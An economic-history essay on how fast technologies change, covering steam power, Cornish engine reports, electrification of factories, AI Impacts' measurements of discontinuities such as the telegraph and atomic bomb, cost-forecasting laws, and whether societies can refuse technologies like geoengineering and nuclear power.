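On Crafts's figures, output per worker grew a little under 0.4 per cent a year between 1780 and 1831, and steam accounted for at most about a twentieth of that growth. By the 1850s and 1860s steam was contributing perhaps a third, more of it from railways than from factory engines. Steam therefore had its greatest effect on growth about a century after Watt's patent.

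These estimates leave out gains that steam made possible elsewhere. Crafts thinks these gains were negligible before 1850, partly because inventors had developed the main textile machines for other kinds of power. They may have been larger later, for instance when the American Corliss engine, which reached Britain in 1861, gave factories smoother power. Counting them would probably make the late peak more pronounced.

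The low figure calculated for 1800 may understate what Britain would have lost over several decades without steam pumps, which kept deep coal mines from flooding. Horses or waterwheels could have replaced a few engines at modest extra cost, but perhaps not all of them as mines went deeper. Britain also used coal to heat houses and, increasingly, to smelt iron.

### The engines of Cornwall

While steam progressed slowly in factories, steam engines improved rapidly in the copper and tin mines of Cornwall. Cornwall's coal came by sea from Wales, so mine owners cared a great deal about fuel use. Engineers there measured an engine's "duty", the number of pounds of water it could raise by one foot on a bushel of coal. The best Newcomen engine of 1772 had a duty of about 9.5 million. Watt's engines reached 18 million and later 26 million, because they condensed the steam in a separate chamber, which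 avoided reheating the cylinder at every stroke.

Nuvolari (2001), in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*, describes how Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton put up 49 pumping engines in Cornwall between 1777 and 1801. They charged mine owners a third of what the engines saved on coal compared with a Newcomen engine doing the same work. They also used Watt's patent, which Parliament had extended to 1800, to stop others from developing rival designs. Jonathan Hornblower had made a two-cylinder engine in 1781 but could not develop it freely. Some owners installed engines that infringed the patent, and the courts upheld it in 1799. When it expired the next year, Cornish mines stopped ordering from Boulton and Watt.

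For about a decade after that, the engines did not improve, because owners were content to have stopped paying. Then in 1811 a group of mine managers began to publish a monthly report on each engine's design, operation and duty, to spread the best methods and encourage the engineers to compete. Joel Lean, a respected manager, compiled the first reports, and publication continued until 1904.

At about the same time, Richard Trevithick built a high-pressure pumping engine in Cornwall and did not patent it, so anyone could copy it. Other engineers raised the pressure, let the steam expand for longer, enlarged the boilers and reduced heat loss. The engineer William Pole wrote in 1844 that, since the early 1820s, the average duty had risen from 28 million to more than 50 million, and the duty of the best engines from 47 million to more than 100 million. Pole found it hard to say who had made which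 improvement, or when.

The economist Robert Allen had named this pattern "collective invention" in 1983, meaning that competing firms freely share their designs and results, and each builds on what the others have learned. Allen's own case was the iron industry of Cleveland, in north-east England, between 1850 and 1875. Firms there told one another how tall their furnaces were and how hot they ran the air blast. Furnace height and blast temperature rose step by step, and the furnaces used less fuel.

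Nuvolari gives several reasons why Cornish mines shared information when most firms kept it secret. Nobody had a good theory of steam engines, so engineers learned mainly by comparing existing ones. Investors typically held shares in several mines and benefited when engines improved across the district. Mines hired engineers for one engine at a time, so an engineer with good published results could expect more work. People also remembered the disputes with Boulton and Watt over Watt's patent. Of 873 British steam-engine patents between 1750 and 1852, Cornish engineers took out only 14, and only six of those came after the reports began.

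This is strong evidence that many small, shared improvements can add up to a large one. It is less clear how much of the gain came from the reports, because high-pressure steam arrived at almost the same time. Mines also chose whether to take part, so owners with poor engines could stay out and make the average look better. The improvements did little for the rest of Britain at first. Coal was cheap in Lancashire, so mill owners there had less reason to save it.

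### Macroinventions

The Cornish record fits gradualism well, but it starts from a machine that others had invented. For Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, that starting point needs its own explanation. He distinguishes microinventions, "small, incremental steps that improve, adapt and streamline existing techniques", from macroinventions, radical new ideas "without a clear precedent" (quoted in Nuvolari 2026, *Innovation as economic history*).

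Mokyr thinks microinventions and macroinventions have different causes. Microinventions respond to prices and profits, so economists can often explain them. Cornish engineers, for example, saved coal because it was expensive. Macroinventions depend much more on luck and on particular people, and higher rewards do not reliably produce them. But they open up new lines of work that small improvements cannot, as the steam engine did and a better waterwheel could not, and without them improvements to old methods would eventually run out.

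This is the best case for real breaks in technology, because it is compatible with all the evidence of gradual improvement. Mokyr doubts that Britain had more macroinventions than its neighbours, but he thinks it was better at improving them, including French ones such as chlorine bleaching. A break in ideas may also take a long time to affect output. If Newcomen's engine of 1712 was a macroinvention, well over a century passed before steam had its peak effect on growth.

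Macroinventions without precursors are still hard to find. Before Newcomen built his steam engine, Denis Papin had moved a piston with condensing steam in 1690, and Thomas Savery had patented a steam pump in 1698. A macroinvention may be easier to recognise by how much improvement follows it than by whether it had precursors, but nobody can apply that test until decades later.

Mokyr (2000) gives more useful evidence about timing in *Natural History and Economic History*. Surgeons and patients had wanted anaesthetics for as long as there had been surgery. Chemists first made ether in 1540. Joseph Priestley discovered nitrous oxide in 1772, and Humphry Davy suggested using it in operations in 1799. An anonymous note described ether's effects in 1818, but the American doctor Crawford Long did not operate with it until 1842. Mokyr thinks doctors could have started using ether a century earlier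 and spared huge numbers of people terrible pain.

The case shows that a useful invention can be within reach for generations without anyone making it. But it also looks like a multiple invention. The dentist Horace Wells tried nitrous oxide in 1844, William Morton made ether famous in 1846, and James Simpson introduced chloroform in 1847. After three centuries of neglect, four people turned to anesthesia within five years, so something had probably changed, perhaps in what people thought surgery should be like. Chance may better explain why nobody used anesthesia in 1800 than why several people did in the 1840s.

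Mokyr also explains why improvements continued after 1800, although earlier bursts of invention had faded. People who know that a technique works but not why can improve it only by trial and error, and eventually get stuck. He thinks this happened in China after its great period of invention in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. In eighteenth-century Europe, and especially in Britain, scholars and craftsmen increasingly shared what they knew about nature.

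Allen instead attributes Britain's lead to high wages and cheap coal, which made machines that saved labour and burned coal profitable there first. Mokyr replies that industry often grew first in counties with low wages and plenty of skilled mechanics. Nuvolari suspects that both explanations will prove partly right.

### Why factories had to be rebuilt for electricity

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Paul David answered in 1990 with "The Dynamo and the Computer". He pointed out that an observer in 1900 was about as far in time from Edison's lamp of 1879 as economists in 1990 were from the first microprocessors, and that electricity had also fallen short of expectations at that stage. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) repeats David's figures. Around 1900 only 3 per cent of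 American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machinery.

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes how a single steam engine or waterwheel powered a factory at that time by turning long steel shafts hung from the ceilings. Leather belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines, and to other storeys through holes in the floors. These holes helped fires spread. All the shafts turned all day even if only one machine was working. If the engine or a main shaft broke down, a whole room or the whole factory stopped. Machines had to stand in rows beside the shafts, whatever order the work required.

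Manufacturers adopted electricity in three stages:

- In the 1880s and early 1890s they replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This let a mill use power from a distant river but changed nothing on the factory floor.
- From the later 1890s they used several motors, each driving a short shaft for a group of machines. They could now switch off a group that was not in use.
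- Finally they gave each machine its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive, and removed the shafts.

In the last stage, without heavy shafts overhead, managers could build factories with lighter walls and a single storey. They could place machines in the order of the work, so materials no longer travelled back and forth. They could also repair or move one machine without stopping the rest. These changes saved much more than the reduction in energy use did.

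Owners were slow to replace their old factories. David argued that it did not pay to knock down a sound building to gain the advantages of a new one, so many firms added motors to what they had. Architects and engineers also needed experience with the new kind of plant, and electricity from large power stations became much cheaper only after about 1914. According to David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, motors provided just over half of factory power in 1919 and nearly 80 per cent in 1929.

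Productivity then rose quickly. Devine's figures show that American manufacturers produced 64 per cent more in 1929 than in 1919, with 5 per cent fewer hours of work and only 8 per cent more capital. Output per unit of capital had been falling for the forty years before that. David and Wright estimate that manufacturing productivity, after allowing for labour and capital, grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades and by more than 5 per cent a year in the 1920s.

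David and Wright also found that the gains were widespread. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries, which suggests a common cause. In the economist Arnold Harberger's terms, the growth was like yeast, which makes a whole loaf rise, rather than mushrooms, which pop up here and there. The industries that electrified more also tended to get more from their capital.

Electricity was one of several common causes. The First World War and then American laws in the early 1920s cut off mass immigration from Europe. After 1920, hourly wages relative to other prices were 50 to 70 per cent higher than a decade earlier. Firms became choosier about whom they hired and kept workers longer. Henry Ford had also let other manufacturers study his assembly line, and they copied it. David and Wright think electricity and the new labour market reinforced each other, so motors alone cannot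 explain the whole jump.

Factory electrification was both gradual and sudden. Motors spread over more than forty years, in three stages that look like slow adaptation, but output per worker jumped in the 1920s, once enough factories had the whole arrangement.

Electricity had its largest effect on American growth about forty years after the first commercial power stations opened. Crafts estimates that steam took about eighty years after Watt's engine to reach the same point. He also estimates that computers and telecommunications added 0.68 points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, more than steam added in its best period. Part of that gap reflects how American statisticians adjust prices for better computers, but Crafts thinks the gap is too large for this to explain all of it. He finds it more puzzling that economists expected so much from computers so soon.

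### Counting what people use

The historian David Edgerton thinks these delays reveal a fault in how people write about technology. In *The Shock of the Old* (2006) he argued that most histories of technology are histories of invention, which place steam in the eighteenth century and electricity in the 1880s, when hardly anyone used either. A history of use would place both later. Steam was far more important in 1900 than in 1800, in relative as well as absolute terms. Crafts's figures support this, with steam supplying about a fifth of the power in the table above in 1800 and 98 per cent in 1907.

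A history of use also includes old technologies that stay in use or spread. The German army relied on horses to move most of its supplies and guns in the Second World War, and used more of them than in the First. Edgerton wrote about corrugated iron, sewing machines and bicycles in poor countries, and about repair, which employs many more people than invention does. He also warned that wide use doesn't prove importance, because a widely used machine may be only a little better than the alternative, as Fogel had said of railroads.

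His argument also bears on determinism. A claim that technology shapes a society has to be about the technology people there use, which is always a mixture of old and new. It makes little sense to explain life in 1900 by the electric motor, which was not yet widely used. This is a useful correction to the habit of naming periods after recent inventions.

How widely a technology is used today is a poor guide to how widely it will be used later. In 1900, steam provided about 80 per cent of the power in American factories and electric motors less than 5 per cent. By 1929, electric motors provided 78 per cent.

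## 2015 to 2020: measuring sudden jumps in technological trends

Steam and electricity took decades to raise national output much, but the machines themselves may have improved quickly. Checking this requires collecting records of machines' speed, size, power or price and looking for sudden jumps. The most direct attempt, led by Katja Grace, began in 2015 at AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, California, that wanted to know whether artificial intelligence might one day improve abruptly.

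The group started with two examples of sudden jumps, nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors. Hsu (2015), in *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, reported that the group offered between $50 and $500 for more examples. It collected about ninety suggestions and had studied about twenty areas of technology by 2020.

### Turning a jump into years

A discontinuity is a jump in a measured trend, and its size is given in years of progress at the earlier rate. In an example from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a record had been rising by two units a year and reached 600 five years ago, and a new machine now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of earlier progress. Five of those years have already passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

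The researchers recorded every discontinuity equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and called those of at least a hundred years large. They called a discontinuity "robust" if they judged that it clearly broke with an established trend, because a point off the trend line means little when data are sparse. To estimate the earlier rate, they usually assumed that a measure had grown by either the same amount or the same percentage each year.

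The transatlantic telegraph is a real example of the calculation. Until 1858, every message between Europe and America went by ship. The fastest steamships averaged about 14 knots and took about nine days to cross. That year, a company laid a cable between Ireland and Newfoundland. Queen Victoria's 98-word greeting took 16 hours to send, and President James Buchanan's 149-word reply took 10 hours, according to Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018).

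AI Impacts measured the speed of a message of 140 characters, or about 25 words. At the speed of Buchanan's reply, that takes about an hour and 40 minutes, and a ship would have to sail at roughly 1,800 knots to match it. Columbus's second crossing, in 1493, averaged 5.8 knots, so ships had sped up by about 0.24 per cent a year since then. At that rate, getting from 14 knots to 1,800 takes

log(1,800 / 14) / log(1.0024) ≈ 2,000 years

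This is close to the 2,085 years in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed*, which draws on more ship records. The estimate depends heavily on the assumptions, though. It falls to about 1,650 years at the speed of the Queen's message, and it would be almost 80,000 years if ships had gained the same fraction of a knot each year instead of the same percentage.

The cable also worked poorly. It carried about 400 messages before an engineer ruined it by raising the voltage, and lasting service began only in 1866. Grace (2020) calculated in *Discontinuous progress in history* that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

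### Ten jumps of more than a century

By April 2020, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) had examined 38 trends and found 88 discontinuities of more than ten years' progress. Eighteen of the trends had none. The 88 discontinuities came from 63 events, because one event can affect several trends. Ten events caused large, robust discontinuities, and another five caused robust ones of between ten and a hundred years. For the other 48, the trends were too short or irregular to be sure that the jumps were real.

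| Date | Event | What it improved | Years of progress at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| 1858 | The ship *Great Eastern* | Ship size | About 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second working transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Greatest altitude reached | 227 |
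| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | First intercontinental missile | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| 1987 | The ceramic superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

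Four of the ten jumps are in records for crossing the Atlantic, and they happened because a new kind of machine began making the crossing. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909, but it could fly only hundreds of feet. Aeroplanes got faster and flew further over the next sixteen years, so their progress was much smoother than the Atlantic record suggests. That record rose about fourfold at once in 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across without stopping.

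The first ballistic missile able to cross the ocean was bound to cause a jump in crossing speed. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it needs a speed of about 7,000 knots to get across, and the record for aircraft was 288 knots. Grace thought someone following the progress of rockets could have forecast the jump.

Other jumps happened mainly because someone wanted something extreme. Isambard Kingdom Brunel made the *Great Eastern* about five times as heavy as any earlier ship. It never filled its holds and lost money for years, until its owners sold it for laying cables, including the 1866 transatlantic telegraph cable. Nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. The Egyptians built five record-breaking pyramids in about a century, the tallest of them 146.5 metres high, and then nobody built anything taller for almost four thousand years. The Paris Gun could send a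 shell 42 kilometres up, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city, so the Germans used it mainly to frighten Parisians. Better know-how mattered more for the George Washington Bridge, whose designer relied on a new theory that a very long deck needs much less stiffening.

The jumps were also concentrated in measures of what the group called product features, such as ship size, which are useful but not the main purpose of the product. The 16 measures of this kind averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests this is because people look hard for small improvements in measures they care a lot about, and usually find them. Steamship companies, for example, competed for a speed title called the Blue Riband, and their records rose in small steps. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic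 passenger travel* treats this as only weak support, which is fair, since it is one case.

A jump may also signal faster progress to come. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Superconductors, which carry current without resistance when cold enough, are an example. The record temperature for superconductivity had risen by about 0.4 degrees a year, and physicists thought theory ruled out anything much above 30 kelvin. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found an unexpected ceramic superconductor that worked at about that temperature. Researchers then tried similar materials and passed 90 kelvin in 1987 and 120 in 1988. Grace called the link between jumps and faster growth a quick observation that someone should check.

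### Famous inventions without a jump

Doctors first treated a patient with penicillin in 1941, and American firms mass-produced it between 1942 and 1944. AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* reports no discontinuity of more than ten years in American syphilis deaths between 1916 and 2015. Deaths fell a great deal in the middle of the century, but they fell fastest slightly before penicillin came into wide use. Doctors already had an arsenic-based drug that worked on patients who could tolerate it. Penicillin was far less unpleasant, so more patients probably finished their course, but the researchers could not find figures for that. They studied only syphilis, and penicillin may have changed deaths from infected wounds or pneumonia more abruptly.

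Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 may have been 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend in cotton cleaned per worker, but the data are poor, and two obscure earlier gins look like much bigger jumps. American cotton production was rising as fast before Whitney as after. The printing press changed the growth rate of book production in western Europe more clearly than its level. The number of books produced had been doubling every 104 years, and afterwards it doubled every 43.

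The jet engine did not cause a jump in aircraft speed records either. Between 1903 and 1976, only one record was more than ten years ahead of the previous trend. The Fairey Delta 2, a British research aircraft, set it in 1956, 19 years ahead of the trend and 17 years after jets first flew.

### The atomic bomb

The jump in explosive power is the hardest for a gradualist to explain away. Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT would do the same work as one kilogram of it. Over about a thousand years, this number rose from around 0.5 for gunpowder to around 2 for the best chemical explosives. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki in 1945 weighed about 4.7 tonnes and exploded with the force of about 21,000 tonnes of TNT, a ratio of around 4,500. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* equates this jump to about 7,000 years of progress on the earlier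 trend, or more than 3,000 if that trend is fitted differently.

Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, offered two reasons for the sudden jump in explosive power that came with nuclear weapons. Nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, with almost nothing in between. A nuclear explosion also needs a minimum amount of material, the critical mass, to start a chain reaction, so inventors could not begin with a feeble version and improve it. A reader correctly pointed out that weak nuclear weapons are possible, and that the United States later built one with the force of only about 10 tons of TNT. But its warhead weighed only about 23 kilograms, so it was still around 400 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT.

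The work behind the jump took longer. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in Berlin in December 1938, and from 1939 most physicists came to think a bomb was plausible. In 1942 chemists isolated the first weighable amount of plutonium, a few millionths of a gram. Three years later, the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms. The Manhattan Project, which made the bombs, cost about $26 billion in 2014 dollars, about 90 per cent of it for factories and producing the uranium and plutonium. According to *How Have Nuclear Weapons Evolved Since Oppenheimer and the Trinity Test?* (Park, 2023), the project took three years, and only weeks passed between the first test and the bombing of Hiroshima.

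The atomic bomb took a great deal of small, cumulative work, but only seven years of it, after a thousand years of slow progress in explosives. Grace guessed that the war led the United States to spend heavily to get the bomb sooner, but that the bomb's power came from physics. If that is right, a world at peace would have built its first bomb later, but that bomb would not have been much less powerful for its weight.

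The atomic bomb was not clearly cheaper than TNT. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, while an additional Nagasaki-type bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or about $111,000 including a share of the cost of the factories. These figures are rough because the cost of an additional bomb comes from an anecdote about an admiral and the price of TNT excludes the bomb casing.

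Destruction also did not jump as much as explosive power. In a single night in March 1945, American firebombing killed around 100,000 people in Tokyo, comparable to the number who died at Hiroshima, though the Tokyo raid took about 280 bombers rather than one. The larger change came afterwards, as states built arsenals that could destroy many cities within hours.

### Choosing the cases and the curve

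AI Impacts studied 38 trends that somebody already thought looked abrupt and found a large, robust discontinuity in 12 of them (32 per cent). Because of this selection, that share does not show how common jumps are, and the researchers treated it as a loose upper limit.

In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere (2020) tried to avoid selecting for sudden jumps by using a list that had not been compiled with them in mind. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia history of technology, read about each one, and judged whether it had advanced abruptly. He found 12 big discontinuities (24 per cent) and guessed that about a third of these, or 4 of the 50, would pass AI Impacts' stricter test.

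AI Impacts had measured eight of the technologies on Sempere's list and found jumps in three, though he thought nearly all eight might have had a big one. If the same share of his 12 held up, that would be four or five in 50. This suggests that a quick reading finds more jumps than the data support, although eight cases are too few to settle it. The two also disagreed about whether to count the fall in book prices after printing. Sempere thought it odd that this had not qualified as large and robust, while AI Impacts doubted the price data and noted that prices had fallen about as sharply when paper replaced parchment.

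Whether a technology shows a sudden jump can depend on how progress is measured. The 1858 transatlantic telegraph cable was about 2,000 years ahead of trend for sending a short message. But AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) found no discontinuity of more than ten years between 1840 and 2015 in another measure engineers use, a line's capacity multiplied by its length. AI Impacts researchers have since admitted to errors in the details but think the conclusion stands. Similarly, the ship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of trend in size, but Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* found that it was only about 40 years ahead in length.

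The *Great Eastern* also shows how much the curve matters. In AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size*, the comparison is with the Royal Navy's largest warships, because there was no good series for all ships. Their cargo capacity had been growing faster and faster, and this formula fits it well:

tonnage = (1 / (*c* × year + *d*))^(1/3)

Here *c* and *d* are constants. Since *c* is negative, the denominator reaches zero in about 1869, when the formula gives ships of infinite size. The *Great Eastern* of 1858 was only 11 years ahead of this curve, because it predicted ships of every size by about 1869. The researchers reported both answers. The curve fits the past better than steady percentage growth does, but it soon failed as a forecast, so the ship was probably exceptional.

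Even a perfect measurement would not show how sudden a change felt or how it affected people. One commenter on Sempere's study asked whether progress in large ships had been continuous from the point of view of Tokugawa Japan. Commodore Perry's steamships were an ordinary step forward to a British shipbuilder, but not to the Japanese officials who met them in 1853, because Japan had missed the steps in between.

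### Moore's law

The size of a jump in years also depends on how fast the old trend was growing. The *Great Eastern* was about six times as big as the largest warships before it, which equalled four centuries of progress because warships had been growing by about 0.4 per cent a year. On a trend that grows by 40 per cent a year, a sixfold jump equals about five years of progress, and AI Impacts would not have counted it. Even the jump in explosive power would equal only about 23 years on such a trend.

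Computer chips have followed a trend of about that speed. Gordon Moore, who later ran the chipmaker Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed his forecast to a doubling about every two years. The trend became known as Moore's law, a name people now also use for any technology that gets cheaper or better by a roughly constant percentage each year.

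Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how well past cost trends predict the future cost of 53 technologies. Costs changed at widely different rates. After inflation, coal cost about the same in 2013 as in 1890, while American nuclear power became two or three times as expensive. Solar panels cost about $1,910 per watt of capacity in 1956, in 2013 dollars, and 82 cents in 2013.

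Farmer and Lafond treated each technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + *μ* + a random shock

The drift, *μ*, is the average yearly change and is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. Because the shocks add up, forecasts get worse the further ahead they look. If *K* is the typical size of a shock and someone uses *m* yearly changes to forecast *τ* years ahead, the expected squared error is

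*K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

Forecast errors come from future shocks and from misjudging the drift, the average yearly change. The second source of error grows faster as the forecast period lengthens. Suppose costs typically move 15 per cent a year away from the trend, and a forecaster has five years of data. A forecast for next year will usually be within about 18 per cent of the truth. A forecast for ten years ahead will usually be within a factor of 2.3, or 1.8 with twenty years of data.

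To test the method, Farmer and Lafond made forecasts as if from many past dates and compared them with what happened. Shocks tended to persist from year to year, which made the errors larger, but the formula worked well after adjusting for this. Trends sometimes broke, though not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless. Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5 per cent chance that solar panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. By the mid-2020s the price had fallen by more than half.

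These results are compatible with the jumps that AI Impacts found. Farmer and Lafond studied only costs, which nearly every manufacturer tries to reduce, while most of the jumps were in size, speed or power. Nuclear weapons, for example, brought a jump in explosive power per unit of weight, but not clearly in cost.

### Why the trend held

MacKenzie argued from his study of missile guidance that a technological trend can be a self-fulfilling prophecy. Moore's law is the usual example. From the 1990s, chipmakers published shared roadmaps that set out how small the parts of a chip should be in each coming year. A chip factory needs machines and materials from many suppliers, who take years to develop them, so each firm planned around the dates the others expected to meet. A firm that fell behind lost customers, and a firm that tried to get far ahead would have lacked suitable equipment. The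 industry stopped publishing its international roadmap in 2016, by which time fewer firms could afford to keep up.

This explains the regular pace of Moore's law better than it explains why chips could keep shrinking. Hard drives, which rely on different physics, also improved exponentially, as did many products whose makers had no shared roadmap. Expecting progress is also not enough to produce it. For several decades, American forecasts of the cost of nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

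Another possibility is that costs fall because people make more of a thing. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. This is now called Wright's law:

cost = cost of the first unit × *X*^*ω*

Here *X* is the total number built so far. If each doubling of *X* cuts the cost by 20 per cent, *ω* is about −0.32. At that rate, if the first aeroplane costs 100, the second costs 80, the fourth 64 and the eighth about 51.

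If costs fall with time alone, as in Moore's law, subsidising solar panels would not change their price in 2030. Under Wright's law, costs fall with production, so the subsidy would make panels cheaper sooner.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, compared Moore's law, which predicts cost from time, with Wright's law, which predicts it from total production. Across 51 products, the two forecast about equally well, because production usually grows at a steady rate. If the total built doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 per cent, the cost falls about 7 per cent a year, so time predicts it as well as total production does. Wright's law would do better only where production had risen and fallen a lot. It is also hard to tell from the data whether higher production lowers costs or lower costs raise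 production, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

War production offers a way to separate the effect of production volume on costs from that of a trend over time, because governments at war order huge numbers of weapons whatever they cost. Lafond, Diana Greenwald and J. Doyne Farmer later did this using American military production in the Second World War. They attributed roughly half of the fall in costs to the growing number of units built, and the other half to a trend that continued regardless of volume.

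## Whether a society can refuse a technology, 2015 to 2026

Governments spend freely in wartime because they fear what an enemy could do with better weapons. In 2015 Allan Dafoe based a theory of technological determinism on that kind of fear. He tried to explain when determinism is true, whereas earlier scholars had mostly argued over whether it was.

Part of his answer was that history looks more determined at a large scale and more open to choice at a small one. The historian Thomas Misa had argued in the 1980s that historians who closely study a firm or a workshop can never give machines a causal role.

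Dafoe proposed that large groups might have less choice over long periods because of what he called military-economic adaptationism. Some groups adopt a technology that makes them richer or better armed, while others decline it, perhaps for excellent reasons. The adopters then outgrow, outbid or conquer the others, who have to copy them or lose land, trade and people. Eventually nearly every surviving group uses the technology, even if most would have preferred a world without it. Dafoe repeated the argument in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, where he described the groups that hold out as "losing their resources to the new, more fit group".

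How quickly a country falls behind by refusing a technology depends on the size of the advantage it gives up. Suppose only one of two equal countries adopts a technology that adds one percentage point a year to growth. After ten years the adopter's economy is about 10 per cent larger, and after a century it is 2.7 times as large. If the technology adds only a tenth of a point, the adopter needs the whole century to get 10 per cent ahead. A country can refuse many technologies like the second without much danger.

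Dafoe treated this as one case of a more general process, in which technologies survive if they suit whatever selects them. The result looks like social shaping where riders with different tastes chose among the high-wheeled bicycles, and more like determinism where rival navies chose among warships.

Some evidence suggests that competition between states speeds the adoption of technology. In *Technological Change and the International System*, the political scientists Helen Milner and Sondre Solstad used more than 90,000 observations of how fast countries took up twenty important technologies between 1820 and 2008. Countries adopted them faster in periods when power was spread more evenly among states, so that each had more rivals to worry about. But all twenty technologies did spread, so the study can't show that refusing a technology is impossible.

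A group can also refuse a technology when a larger society competes on its behalf. The Amish in the United States refuse to own cars or connect their houses to the electricity grid, yet their population doubles about every twenty years. They live in a country that has cars and an air force, so they don't have to compete with other states themselves.

### Three resisted temptations

To test whether refusal is possible, researchers need cases in which somebody had a lot to gain and still held back. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, the group that measured sudden jumps, wrote up three in *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023). He looked for cases in which the worry was about harm to other people rather than to the decision-maker. The table gives his estimates for geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials, and adds three cases that he did not study.

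| Technology | What adopters stood to gain | Who held back, and for how long | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling the planet with reflective particles | About $10 billion a year for a large country | Every country, since scientists proposed it in 1974 | Lower emissions, sea walls |
| Nuclear power | $16 billion a year in the United States, and thousands of lives | Italy since 1990, Germany since 2023, the United States partly since the 1970s | Coal, gas, imported power, renewables |
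| Infecting volunteers to test COVID-19 vaccines | A vaccine perhaps two months sooner | Ethics boards and regulators, during 2020 | Ordinary vaccine trials |
| Cloning people | Little, and only after decades | Most governments, since 1997 | Fertility treatment |
| Firearms in Japan | Military strength | The Tokugawa shogunate limited them for over 200 years | None needed while there was peace |
| Nuclear weapons | Protection from attack | About 185 states, since 1945 | An alliance with a nuclear power |

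Geoengineering of this kind would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year, and Heninger put the benefit to the world at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. But it is hard to identify any single actor with a strong incentive to pay for it. A coastal city can build sea walls for the same money or less, and an oil company might lose its customers in a boycott. A large country might gain $10 billion a year, or about 0.04 per cent of American national income. Dafoe's kind of competition hardly applies either, because the cooling would reach everyone, whoever paid for it, so a country that declined would not fall behind one that went ahead.

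The refusal worked by stopping research. Until 2006, publishing on solar geoengineering was taboo, and one or two papers came out a year. Paul Crutzen, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on the ozone layer, broke the taboo, and by 2009 there were more than fifty. Since 2010, scientists have twice proposed outdoor tests of putting particles into the stratosphere, and opponents stopped both. Governments will not use an untested method, and campaigners oppose the tests partly because nobody has shown that the method is safe.

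People have continued to block experiments since Heninger wrote. Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024) describes how the city council of Alameda, California, unanimously rejected a test of cloud brightening, a related idea. Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) judged current governance unfit to guide planetary-scale changes. This refusal depends on very few people going ahead anyway. In 2022 an American start-up, Make Sunsets, released balloons carrying a little sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking anyone, and the Mexican government announced a ban in response.

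Heninger thinks the risks of geoengineering are much smaller than those of warming. If he is wrong, countries may have held back out of ordinary prudence. Geoengineering could shift rainfall, and if people stopped it abruptly after several decades, much of the warming it had held off would arrive within years.

Nuclear power is a better case because countries with similar technology made opposite choices. France responded to the 1973 oil crisis by building reactors, without a parliamentary debate, and now gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from them. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl accident, and their government had closed all four of the country's plants by 1990. A later government tried to bring nuclear power back, but 94 per cent of voters rejected the plan in 2011, just after the accident at Fukushima in Japan. Fukushima also led Germany to close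 its reactors.

AI Impacts reports an estimate that closing half of Germany's nuclear plants cost $1.6 billion a year in extra running costs and $1.8 billion a year in climate damage, and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. The estimated savings from less waste and a lower risk of accidents were about $0.2 billion a year.

Heninger imagined the United States getting a fifth of its electricity from cheaper nuclear plants instead of coal. That is 800 million megawatt-hours a year, so saving $20 on each would save $16 billion a year. Coal kills about 25 people for each million megawatt-hours, so the switch would also save around 20,000 lives a year. Without the switch, the loss of life is terrible, but the lost money equals less than two weeks of American economic growth, which is too little to let any rival overtake the United States.

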